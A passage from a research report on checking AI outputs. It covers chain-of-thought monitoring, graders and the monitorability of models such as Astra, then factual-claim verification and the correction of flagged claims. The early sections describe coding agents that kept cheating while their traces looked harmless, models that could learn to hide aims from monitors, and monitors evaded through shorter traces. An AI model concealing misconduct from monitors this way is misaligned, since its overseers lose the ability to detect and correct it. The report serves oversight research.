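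OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model misbehaves less, and it describes monitoring as an extra layer of protection behind the model's own good behavior. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Some of that drop could be because Astra's shorter traces gave the monitor less to find. But serious misconduct is often visible in the model's actions too, so the shorter traces probably don't explain all of it.

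The trend behind the decline will probably continue. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models, and tests by the AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Monitors have less to read when models need to write less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that stronger base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its trace. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how well monitoring works, but OpenAI concludes from them that more capable models will be harder to monitor. Its 2025 research was more encouraging, reporting that reinforcement learning at the scale then used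 did not meaningfully reduce monitorability.

Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass text through the same layers several times and so do more computation between written words. Some outside experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

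### Keeping traces hidden from graders

During reinforcement learning, automated graders score a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning trace reveals cheating, the model can improve its score by cheating less or by writing less about it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that under strong pressure of this kind, agents went on cheating while their traces looked harmless. It advises developers to keep a trace monitor's verdict out of the reward. OpenAI tries to keep traces hidden from the graders for the same reason.

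Developers have sometimes accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to the reward function during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces in the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI built a system to detect such errors and found similar ones in its own training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

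OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm, since the graders' scores barely changed and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern. The remaining concern is that a model might mention an aim such as gaining power in one attempt in a thousand. If the grader marked down only those attempts, the model could learn to stop mentioning the aim, and the average scores would not show it. The reviewer put the chance of such an effect at perhaps 3%. He also warned that hiding traces from graders may not be enough, because training on outputs alone can change how a model writes its traces, and later models may learn from the traces of earlier ones.

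In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) train models directly to produce informative traces. They reward a model when its trace carries more information about its output, without using a monitor. The method improved monitoring in three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative. It could still miss the problem in the supplier example, because a trace about prices predicts the recommendation well without mentioning the director.

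### Justifications that convince without informing

Users seldom see the full trace. They usually see an explanation written to accompany the answer, which they may use to decide whether the answer is right. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured whether such justifications help in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They gave 19 students answers to 40 competition-level mathematics questions and asked which answers were correct. Half were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with the model's justification. Three small commercial models judged the same answers, either immediately or after writing brief reasoning.

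| Who judged | Correct verdicts, answer only | Correct verdicts, with justification |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models, at once | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models, after brief reasoning | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The students' drop of four verdicts out of 152 is too small to be reliable evidence of harm, but it also shows no benefit. The large gain for models judging immediately is partly due to how the researchers chose the questions, which they selected so that quick verdicts without a justification would be right about half the time.

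For the larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used models as judges. They sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a judge had assessed it correctly without seeing the justification. To measure error verifiability, they took the share of correct verdicts in each group when judges saw the justification, then averaged the four shares. A judge that accepts every answer scores 0.5, as it would with balanced accuracy.

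Training made the models more accurate without making their errors easier to spot. Training one small model, Tulu3.1-8B, on people's preferences between responses made its wrong answers more convincing. Some of its wrong answers to school mathematics questions had fooled a judge who hadn't seen the justification. Judges who read the justification rejected 72% of these answers before this stage of training and 60% after it. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest verifiability, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. Their fluency may explain this, but so may the difficulty of the questions, since strong models tend to fail on harder ones. Sorting answers into four groups only partly corrects for that.

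Rewriting the justifications in numbered steps, formal prose or simpler language lowered verifiability on school mathematics and had mixed effects elsewhere. Wording that expressed more doubt when the model was less confident did not help, because the models' confidence often failed to reflect their errors. Rewrites that added new information did raise verifiability. In mathematics, a rewriting model compared the solution with several other attempts and marked where they disagreed, for gains of 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each atomic claim and the rewritten text marked the doubtful ones, for gains of 0.03 to 0.09.

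### What a clean trace permits one to conclude

If a trace contains a plan to cheat, the operator has good reason to stop the agent and investigate. The plan does not prove that the agent cheated, since OpenAI's monitor also flagged honest runs in which Sol had tried a shortcut and then removed it.

A clean trace supports a weaker conclusion. If the steps pass a reliable check, the written argument supports the answer, provided that its premises are true. If the task is too complicated to complete without written reasoning, the absence of a suspicious plan also makes misconduct less likely. With recall *r* and a share *f* of innocent runs flagged, a pass multiplies the odds of misconduct by

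(1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)

Suppose one run in 100 involves misconduct and the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs. If the monitor misses 19% of the runs with misconduct, as in the AI Security Institute's simulation without traces, the probability of misconduct falls from 1% to about 0.2% when a run passes. If it misses 51%, the probability falls only to about 0.5%. An operator should therefore measure a monitor's error rates with and without the trace before deciding what to show it.

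An operator cannot conclude from a clean trace that nothing else influenced the answer, or that the model has no unwritten aim. If the trace is empty or very short, that evidence is missing, and the operator has to judge the run by the model's actions. Where monitoring matters more than cost, OpenAI's earlier research suggests using a smaller model with more reasoning, which can match a larger model at low effort and is easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and monitoring the new traces also helped.

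## Checking factual claims against sources

A step checker can show that an answer follows if the premises are true. Many premises are factual claims drawn from the generator's training data, such as a date, a dose or the outcome of a court case. Nothing in the trace confirms these claims, so a pipeline needs outside evidence to check them. The standard procedure splits the text into atomic claims, searches for evidence on each one, gives each a verdict and combines the verdicts.

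### One answer from text to verdict

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and the generator answers: "Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre, an inspiring partnership. She won it again in 1911 and wrote her lecture on the train to Stockholm."

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, have a language model prepare each sentence in four steps:

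1. The model finds the part of the sentence that evidence could confirm or contradict. "An inspiring partnership" is an opinion, so it drops out.
2. It rewrites the rest to make sense alone, using only the user's question and the two sentences on either side. "She" becomes "Marie Curie", and "it" becomes "the Nobel Prize in Physics". If the context does not settle what a word refers to, the model reports that it cannot rewrite the sentence.
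3. It notes any relation that splitting might destroy, such as a cause, a negation or the name of the person who made a statement.
4. It splits the sentence into the smallest claims that still preserve those relations.

A search program then looks for evidence on each claim, and a checker compares the two. For the Curie answer, the result would look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
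| Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie | The list of prizewinners names both | Supported |
| Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband | Her biographies agree | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics again in 1911 | Her 1911 prize was in Chemistry | Refuted |
| Marie Curie wrote her 1911 lecture on the train to Stockholm | Nothing either way | Not enough evidence |

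The third verdict depends on the rewriting. If the model had taken "it" to mean "a Nobel Prize", the claim would have been true. The original sentence allows both readings, so the rewriting can create an error or hide one.

Unlike the opinion excluded earlier, the claim about the train is a statement of fact that a letter or diary could settle, but the search found nothing. Some systems have only two verdicts and label such a claim "not supported", the same verdict they give false claims.

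The result also depends on how the verdicts are combined. Two of the four claims are supported, which gives a score of 50%. Leaving out the unresolved claim raises the score to 67%. Under the rule used by Magomere and colleagues, a sentence passes only if all its claims do, so the second sentence fails. The system can then correct the text or withhold it, as the next section describes.

### FActScore, the search-augmented evaluator and VeriScore

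The procedure became standard through FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They asked models for biographies, split these into atomic claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The score for one response is its factual precision:

precision = (supported claims) / (all claims)

FActScore is the average of this figure over all the responses. (Here "precision" refers to the generator's claims, not to the flags raised by a checker.)

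A model can raise its factual precision score by making fewer claims, and raise it further if refusals count as fully supported. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on example answers stripped of facts it could not reliably recall. Its FActScore on 500 biographies was 76.4, compared with 34.1 after ordinary training. But the model declined to write 252 of the biographies, and the scoring counted each refusal as fully supported. In those it did write, 56.2% of claims were supported, up from 36.0%, while the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues describe the model as more conservative and warn against taking the score as evidence that it writes more factually at equal coverage.

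In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination in conversations, a model writes five search queries in turn for each claim, taking the earlier results into account, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

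Wei and colleagues also introduced a score that penalises short answers. It uses a number *K*, the number of supported facts that a reader would want. If a response has *S* supported claims and precision *P*, then

*R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*R* measures how much of the wanted information the response supplies. Suppose *K* is 50. A response with ten claims, all supported, has perfect precision but an *R* of only 0.2, so it scores 0.33. A response with 60 claims, 54 of them supported, scores 0.95. The choice of *K* can change which response ranks higher, since with *K* at 10 the short one would score 1.00 and the long one 0.95.

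VeriScore, also from 2024, changed how claims are extracted. FActScore's instructions were designed for biographies, where nearly every sentence states a checkable fact. When Becker and colleagues considered them for general conversations, they found that the instructions often produced claims that no source could confirm or refute, such as "He has appeared in numerous films", with nothing to show who "he" was, and "There are provided passages", taken from an introductory phrase in the response. VeriScore uses detailed instructions and examples to prompt the model to extract only self-contained claims that can be checked against an outside source.

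### Splitting better and splitting less

Splitting a text into too many claims can do harm even when each claim is accurate. If a text passes only when all its claims pass, the chance of wrongly rejecting it grows with the number of claims, as it does with the number of steps in a long trace. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will pass an entirely correct text 78% of the time when the text is split into eight claims, and 50% of the time when it is split into 23.

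In tests by Magomere and colleagues, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model given FActScore's instructions extracted an average of 22.9 claims per text, and the final verdicts had an average F1 of 65.5%. With VeriScore's instructions, the same model extracted an average of 8.3 claims, and the average F1 rose to 69.8%. A system that hardly split the text, at 1.7 claims, reached 65.9%, although it used different models and worked on whole responses.

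Magomere and colleagues then trained the Llama model to split text to suit a particular checker. They first trained it to imitate 13,700 examples from a model about 50 times its size. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correctly formatted output, claims that led the checker to the right verdict, and claims that met a list of quality criteria, as judged by another model. The average F1 rose to 71.8%, with 8.1 claims per text. That F1 is only two points higher than the score with VeriScore's instructions, which need no training. The gain may also shrink if an operator replaces the checker, because the training adapts the claims to that checker.

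*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks most sentences without splitting them. A language model marks the people, things and dates in a sentence and links each pair that the sentence connects through a checkable fact. If the links connect all the items and no two items are more than three links apart, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. If it refutes any link, it treats the whole sentence as refuted. For links that remain unresolved, the system writes new, more specific claims and searches again.

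The second Curie sentence would probably get this closer treatment because it has at least four links: the prize to Marie Curie, Marie Curie to the lecture, the lecture to the train, and the train to Stockholm.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods, using GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The first three columns of figures show averages per response for 380 long responses on varied subjects. The last column covers three datasets and shows balanced accuracy multiplied by the share of sentences that received a verdict.

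| Method | Units checked | Model calls | Searches | Accuracy × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-augmented evaluator | 94.0 | 125.0 | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 45.3 | 33.6 | 47.4 |
| FastFact | 17.3 | 22.7 | 4.7 | 26.1 |
| ElementCheck | 17.5 | 26.0 | 21.3 | 52.4 |

ElementCheck scored slightly higher than the search-augmented evaluator while using about a fifth as many model calls. FastFact, which relies more on knowledge stored in the model, used even fewer calls but gave verdicts on far fewer sentences. Based on the figures, the search-augmented evaluator appears to have run one search per claim instead of the five in its original design, which may have weakened it.

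The advantage in accuracy is smaller than it appears in the last column. On the 2,468 sentences for which VeriScore, FastFact and ElementCheck all gave verdicts, VeriScore and ElementCheck separated supported sentences from the rest about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 74.4% and 73.8%. ElementCheck did better when it also had to distinguish refuted sentences from unresolved ones (57.1% against 51.8%), which is useful for a system that corrects false claims but only marks uncertain ones.

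The network of links may not be essential either. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues sent the same share of sentences for closer checking, but chose them by length, by the number of items they mentioned or at random. Balanced accuracy was between 65.1% and 65.7%, compared with 66.1% for the network. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from checking fewer sentences closely, and how they are chosen seems to add little.

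### Missing, outdated and repeated evidence

Search engines usually return snippets, short extracts from web pages. Fan and colleagues point out that these can mislead a checker about both true and false claims. The passage that supports a true claim may be in a table or footnote that the snippet omits, and an ambiguous snippet may seem to confirm a false claim. For example, a snippet saying that Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911 could lead a hasty checker to accept that she won the physics prize twice.

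Fan and colleagues' own checker opens the cited pages, including PDF files, and selects the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words. It searches for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if a model rates the evidence as sufficient. Two postgraduate students each spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from answers to research questions. The checker agreed with the students on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the search-augmented evaluator, a difference of about seven claims. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

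Giving a fact-checking model more text does not always help. In a version of ElementCheck without the network, GPT-4o-mini caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences when given ten snippets per sentence, 11% with twenty snippets, and 9% with passages from full web pages. Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material distracted the model. Fan and colleagues had an easier retrieval problem, because the generator's output had already identified the source to open.

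When the system searched again for the parts it could not resolve the first time, it caught many more of the unsupported sentences (52%). But it also passed fewer of the supported ones, 89% instead of 95%. About a fifth of the sentences in this test were unsupported, so only about half of the flags were right.

Sometimes the evidence is not in the collection. About half of the 500 people, places and things in WildHalu, one of the tests that Becker and colleagues used, have no Wikipedia page. A checker limited to Wikipedia can check few claims about them, however good its searches. Some checks also rely on a copy of Wikipedia from 2023. That copy works for comparing models on old biographies, but it would not support a correct answer about anyone elected since. An outdated page is worse than a missing one because it can make the checker reject a true claim with apparent confidence, as the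 old staff handbook did in the parental-leave example.

Web pages that agree may not be independent evidence, since Huang notes that several retrieved copies may derive from one article. If that article is wrong, a checker that counts agreeing pages will become more confident as more pages repeat the error. Recording where each passage came from lets a checker look for shared origins, but it does not establish which source is right. In an experiment that Huang cites, a system that kept source labels had accuracy 2.1 points higher on one set of questions, 0.7 points lower on another, and 0.6 points higher overall.

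Language models may also give too much weight to whatever they retrieve. Huang describes research in which models readily accepted a false but coherent account that contradicted their memory when that account was their only outside source. An operator can test for this by giving the checker a verified passage, then a plausible false one, and comparing the verdicts. If the checker accepts both, its accuracy depends entirely on the quality of the search.

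Evidence can also be missing because the relevant text is elsewhere in the response. Fan and colleagues had to stop checking claims individually in programming answers because a web search would find nothing about a function that the response itself had defined, and a correct call to that function would be marked as invented. Their checker now checks the whole response for any attempt to install, import or call something that does not exist.

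### Checking without a source

If no suitable source exists, or searching takes too many resources, a pipeline can compare the generator's answer with other answers from the same model to the same question. If the original answer was a guess, the others will often differ from it.

The simplest version asks the original question again *m* times and measures how far the new responses support each claim in the first one. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, write the score for a claim *s* as

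score(*s*) = (1/*m*) Σ *p*(response *j* entails *s*)

where a language model or a smaller classifier estimates each probability *p*. If one new response in ten mentions the train to Stockholm and nine mention Curie's husband, the two claims score roughly 0.1 and 0.9.

The simple entailment score penalises any detail that the other responses merely leave out. Scoring the probability that a response does not contradict the claim avoids this, but it easily passes an invented detail that no other response mentions. Bouchard and colleagues found that the simple entailment score did as well as or better than more complex ways of scoring claims. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences.

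Semantic entropy deals with omissions by asking about the claim directly. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues extended it to long texts in 2024. A model turns the claim into a question, such as "In which field did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in 1911?", and the generator answers it several times. The system groups answers that mean the same thing, so "chemistry" and "it was the chemistry prize" count together. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

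*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

*H* is 0.61 if seven of ten answers mean chemistry and three mean physics, and zero if all ten mean the same thing. A system flags the claim when *H* exceeds a chosen limit.

But *H* is also zero if all ten answers are "physics". Semantic entropy measures whether the model's answers agree, and a model that has learned a falsehood well will repeat it every time. Becker and colleagues found clear examples when they tested the factual knowledge of the untrained version of Qwen3-4B. They asked it five differently worded questions about the share of the universe's matter that is dark matter, and sampled two answers to each. All ten answers were about 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The reference answer was 85%. The model also attributed lines from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" to U2's "Beautiful Day" in all ten answers. A consistency check would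 have passed both errors. Huang writes that agreement among samples "supplies no independent witness", so drawing more of them would not help.

Rewording the question can also cause false rejects. Becker and colleagues tested the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 with questions that asked for both the city and the year. Nine of the ten answers gave 1596, but three named the wrong city, so the procedure classed the claim as unknown. The procedure accepted a nearly identical claim because its questions mentioned the previous capital. Of the claims the procedure classed as unknown, 19% received no contradicting answers.

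Sampling is therefore most useful for facts the model has only partly learned. Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about invented artworks and papers, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. Such guesses probably vary more between samples than widely repeated misconceptions do, although Fan and colleagues did not test this.

### Checking each step against retrieved passages

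Some questions need several facts in sequence, and an early error can misdirect the rest of the search. For example, one question might be "In which country was the director of the 2018 film *Roma* born?" The director was Alfonso Cuarón, who was born in Mexico. But Federico Fellini made a film of the same name in 1972, and a generator that picks the wrong passage will correctly report that Fellini was born in Italy. A claim checker that looked only at that statement would find it well supported.

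Kwon, Yoon and Hwang's *An LLM-as-Verifier Framework for Evidence-Grounded Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that checks each step before the generator writes the next. Each step must state one relation between two things, such as "*Roma* (2018) – directed by – Alfonso Cuarón". A separate checking model first looks for steps that are circular or don't connect with earlier ones. It then checks that the source passages contain both things and the relation, and that the relation is correct. If a step fails, the checker explains the problem and suggests a correction, and the generator can try again up to three times. If the first step named Fellini as the director, the checker should reject it because no passage links him to the 2018 film.

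Kwon and colleagues trained the checker, an eight-billion-parameter model, on 11,500 examples of sound and faulty reasoning. They tested it with five open generators on 3,000 questions from three benchmarks.

| Method | Correct answers, average |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, no checking | 76.7% |
| The generator checks its own steps | 75.2% |
| The separate checker | 85.6% |

The gain was largest on the benchmark with the longest chains of facts, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.6%. Self-checking lowered the average, which matches the earlier results on models that review their own answers. Two stronger commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained about three points each on a smaller test of 300 questions.

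The test conditions gave the method advantages that a deployed system lacks. Each question came with ten passages that included all the evidence needed, so the checker never had to search. Kwon and colleagues had also removed the 3% to 14% of questions for which they could not find a fully supported chain of facts, and the checker's training examples came from the same three benchmarks.

Researchers tested one of these limits by withholding a necessary passage. Three small generators answered 44.9% of questions correctly without it. When the checker could report that evidence was missing and write a search query, accuracy rose to 85.8%. This is encouraging, but the test used only 100 questions per benchmark and a collection known to contain the missing passage.

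### What remains with web search

On many older tests, web search seems to have nearly eliminated factual errors. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, about 3% of which are faulty. They built HalluHard to test longer and more specialised answers, with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested has to cite a source for its factual claims.

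Fan and colleagues sampled 100 conversations in each of law, research and medicine, and up to five claims per response. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source did not exist or did not support it. For programming, they counted whole responses rather than individual claims. The table gives the percentage hallucinated for the two models they tested both with and without search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
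|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5, which did best of all the systems tested, but the rate was still about 30%. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law, and Opus did slightly worse on programming.

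These figures count a true claim with the wrong source as a hallucination, so the 30% for Opus is not the share of what it wrote that was false. The checker's verdicts also differ from people's on about one claim in eight. The questions are deliberately hard, and half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations. The results date from February 2026, and newer models probably do better, since GPT-5.2 had already improved on GPT-5 by 13 points without search.

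In the three subjects with citations, errors were more common in longer conversations. A model's earlier answers are part of its input, so later answers build on them, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. A pipeline that checks only the final answer may therefore find errors that it could have caught two turns earlier.

A quick check would miss most of the remaining errors. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share whose content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. A program that only confirms that each cited paper exists, like the reference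 checkers described at the start of this report, would miss at least three quarters of the hallucinated claims that Opus still made with search, and nearly nine tenths of those from GPT-5.2. To catch the rest, the checker has to open the paper and read the relevant passage.

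## Correcting, deleting or withholding what fails a check

When a checker flags a claim, the system still has to decide what the user will read. In the Marie Curie answer, the checker refuted the claim that she won the Nobel Prize in Physics again in 1911, because her prize that year was in Chemistry. The system could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Delete the claim | Nothing about 1911 |
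| Replace it with source text | The matching line from the list of prizewinners |
| Rewrite it | "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" |
| Say less | "She won a second Nobel Prize in 1911" |
| Refuse | "I can't answer this reliably" |
| Ask a person | The answer, after an editor has approved or corrected it |

The best way to handle a flagged sentence depends on how often the checker's flags are right. Rewriting gives the user the most information when the flag is right. But if the checker flagged a true sentence by mistake, rewriting can make it false, whereas deletion only removes it.

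### Deleting, replacing and rewriting compared

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares the first three responses on the same answers. The answers came from RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers that language models wrote from supplied documents and in which people marked the unsupported passages. A trained detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 test answers. The annotators had found unsupported text in 740 of these. They had also found it in 203 answers that the detector missed and the system never repaired.

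A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. The checker, Qwen-2.5-32B, then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and 3,014 claims scored below the cut-off of 0.5. The researchers handled these in three ways:

- Deletion removed all of them.
- Replacement substituted the most similar fragment of the source, or deleted the claim if the fragment failed a further check.
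- Rewriting asked a smaller model for a new version. If that failed the further check, the system tried replacement, then deletion.

The further check rejected new text that contained numbers, dates or names missing from the source, and had the checker judge the edited text again. This check was so strict that even the rewriting method deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims.

In one example, a news article reported that a woman could face 15 years in prison, and the answer added that she was arrested on March 26. Deletion removed the whole sentence, while replacement and rewriting kept the possible prison term and dropped the arrest date. Replacement worked badly on a restaurant review, where it swapped a claim about the ambience for a sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming".

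Three language models then judged whether each complete answer still contained unsupported content.

| Treatment | Text kept | Judged faulty by Qwen-2.5-32B | By Llama-3.1-70B | By Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | about 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

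The judges produce the same ranking but different shares of faulty answers. Deletion lowers the share by 39 points according to Qwen and by 4 according to Gemma. Qwen was also the checker, so it probably rated the results more favorably than the other judges did because the system had already removed the claims it rejected. None of the shares is a believable error rate, since the judges also found fault with 74% to 98% of the 176 answers that the annotators had considered clean.

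The human annotations give a better estimate of what deletion achieves. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the annotated text, and 1,206 of them (17.4%) overlapped a passage the annotators had marked. The checker flagged 1,035 of these, a recall of 0.86, but it also flagged 1,549 unmarked claims, so its precision was only 0.40. Deleting every flagged claim would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 17.4% to 3.9% (171 of the remaining 4,337), but it would also remove 27% of the unmarked claims.

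This low precision explains why the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers. Deletion kept 74.6% of the text in clean answers and rewriting kept 90.0%. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 would have spared 451 unmarked claims and let through 83 more unsupported ones, which may be a good trade-off for some uses. Each task also needs its own cut-off. At 0.5, the system sent half of the claims in question-answering tasks for repair, but only a third of those in summaries.

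Nobody assessed whether readers preferred the repaired answers. Rewriting's 80.1% is the share of text kept, including the misplaced sentence about the menu, so it doesn't measure usefulness.

### Editors that change too much or too little

An editing system can make a text agree better with the evidence by changing what the text is about. Huang describes a comparison of two systems, RARR and EFEC, that revised the same drafts using the same retrieved passages. On questions from real web searches, EFEC raised the drafts' score for support by the evidence by 12.9 points but preserved their full intent in only 16.0% of cases. RARR, which is designed to keep the author's meaning, raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90.0% of cases.

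A very cautious editing model avoids damaging correct text but can leave errors in place. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, Xie and Ni (2026) had two models compare each claim with the original article, Wikipedia and web search results. A third model then changed only the words that the first two had flagged. The system left all 43 faithful summaries in the test unchanged, but it raised the average factuality score of the 57 faulty ones only from 67 to 69 out of 100. With a different editing model, it made no changes.

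In a separate test on 50 examples, three people rated the corrected summaries 4.08 out of 5 for reliability on average, and the originals 3.72. This gain is hard to reconcile with the small number of edits. If the system had changed one summary in ten, the changed summaries would have had to gain an average of 3.6 points to produce it.

A model trained to repair solutions can still spoil correct ones. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), Yue and Qu trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 935 geometry problems to correct wrong solutions and return right ones unchanged. It fixed 5 wrong answers but made 26 right ones wrong, and accuracy fell from 82.6% to 71.2%.

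Those percentages imply a test of 184 problems, with 152 right answers and 32 wrong ones before the repair. The model therefore corrected 16% of the wrong answers and spoiled 17% of the right ones. It needed a correction rate 4.75 times its spoiling rate to break even, by the rule given earlier for models that review their own answers. Yue and Qu conclude that the model had learned to solve each problem again instead of editing the solution it received. When the system started from 16 sampled solutions per problem instead of four, the loss grew to 16.3 points.

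### An audit of 606 flagged claims about heart disease

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, reviewed every flagged claim by hand, whereas most evaluations of repair rely on a model's verdicts about what was wrong. They wrote 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, 100 of them describing patients from published cases, and a practising internist approved them all.

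GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims and compared each with five passages from the guidelines. If the passages contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, and the system checked it again, for up to three rounds. Masimov and colleagues tried four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times, which produced 1,920 final answers. Before any correction, the checker flagged 606 claims.

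| Finding of the audit | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 46.9% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the checker was wrong | 235 | 38.8% |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
| The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

Fewer than half of the flags were therefore correct. Many flags were repeats, because all four retrieval settings checked the same initial answers and many claims recurred between runs. Grouping the repeats leaves 160 distinct claims, of which the internist confirmed 59 as errors. Two-thirds of these errors were wrong numerical limits or recommendations that were too strong or too weak. Six cited a part of the guideline for something it did not contain.

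Better retrieval helped a little. Replacing long passages from all four guidelines with short passages from only the relevant section raised the share of flags that were right from 44.7% to 50.6%, and the number of errors caught by the three runs together from 42 to 47 out of 59. But the short-passage setting used a record of which section each question came from, which a deployed system would have to work out. Claims flagged in all four settings were errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims flagged in only one.

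A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the 59 errors, depending on the setting, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These figures overstate the checker's recall in that the 59 include only errors that at least one run had flagged. They may also understate it, because each run appears to have started from a newly generated answer, and some of the "missed" errors may not have been in that run's answer. The gain from running the checker three times on a single answer might therefore be smaller than the gain measured here.

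### How correction introduced new errors

With each retrieval setting, 85% to 95% of runs ended with no flagged claims, but this doesn't show that the errors were fixed. The system might instead have made a claim vaguer or reworded it so that the checker missed the error.

The system corrected 38 of the 59 confirmed errors and changed eight into weaker, more defensible claims. The other 13 remained wrong, became wrong in a new way, or varied between runs. The system also rewrote many correct claims. The checker had wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline, and correction turned 15 of these into errors.

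The rewriting model could hardly have avoided this, because it was given a correct claim, an explanation of why the claim was supposedly wrong, and an instruction to fix it. The same thing would happen in the parental-leave example if a checker with the old handbook flagged a leave of twenty weeks and the generator changed it to sixteen.

After the last round, 76 claims in the final answers were still flagged. Of these, 27 had been correct from the start and 49 were errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the errors (35%), and 26 were original errors that the system never fixed. Of the remaining six, three came from other editions of the guidelines and three were new.

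Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 flagged claims again, using the same passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors, but it also agreed with 113 of the 235 flags that were wrong. If the system had rewritten only claims that both models rejected, 61% of the flags would have been right instead of 47%, but it would have left 50 real errors alone. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have overlooked some errors for the same reason it made them.

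### Recalculating the reduction in errors

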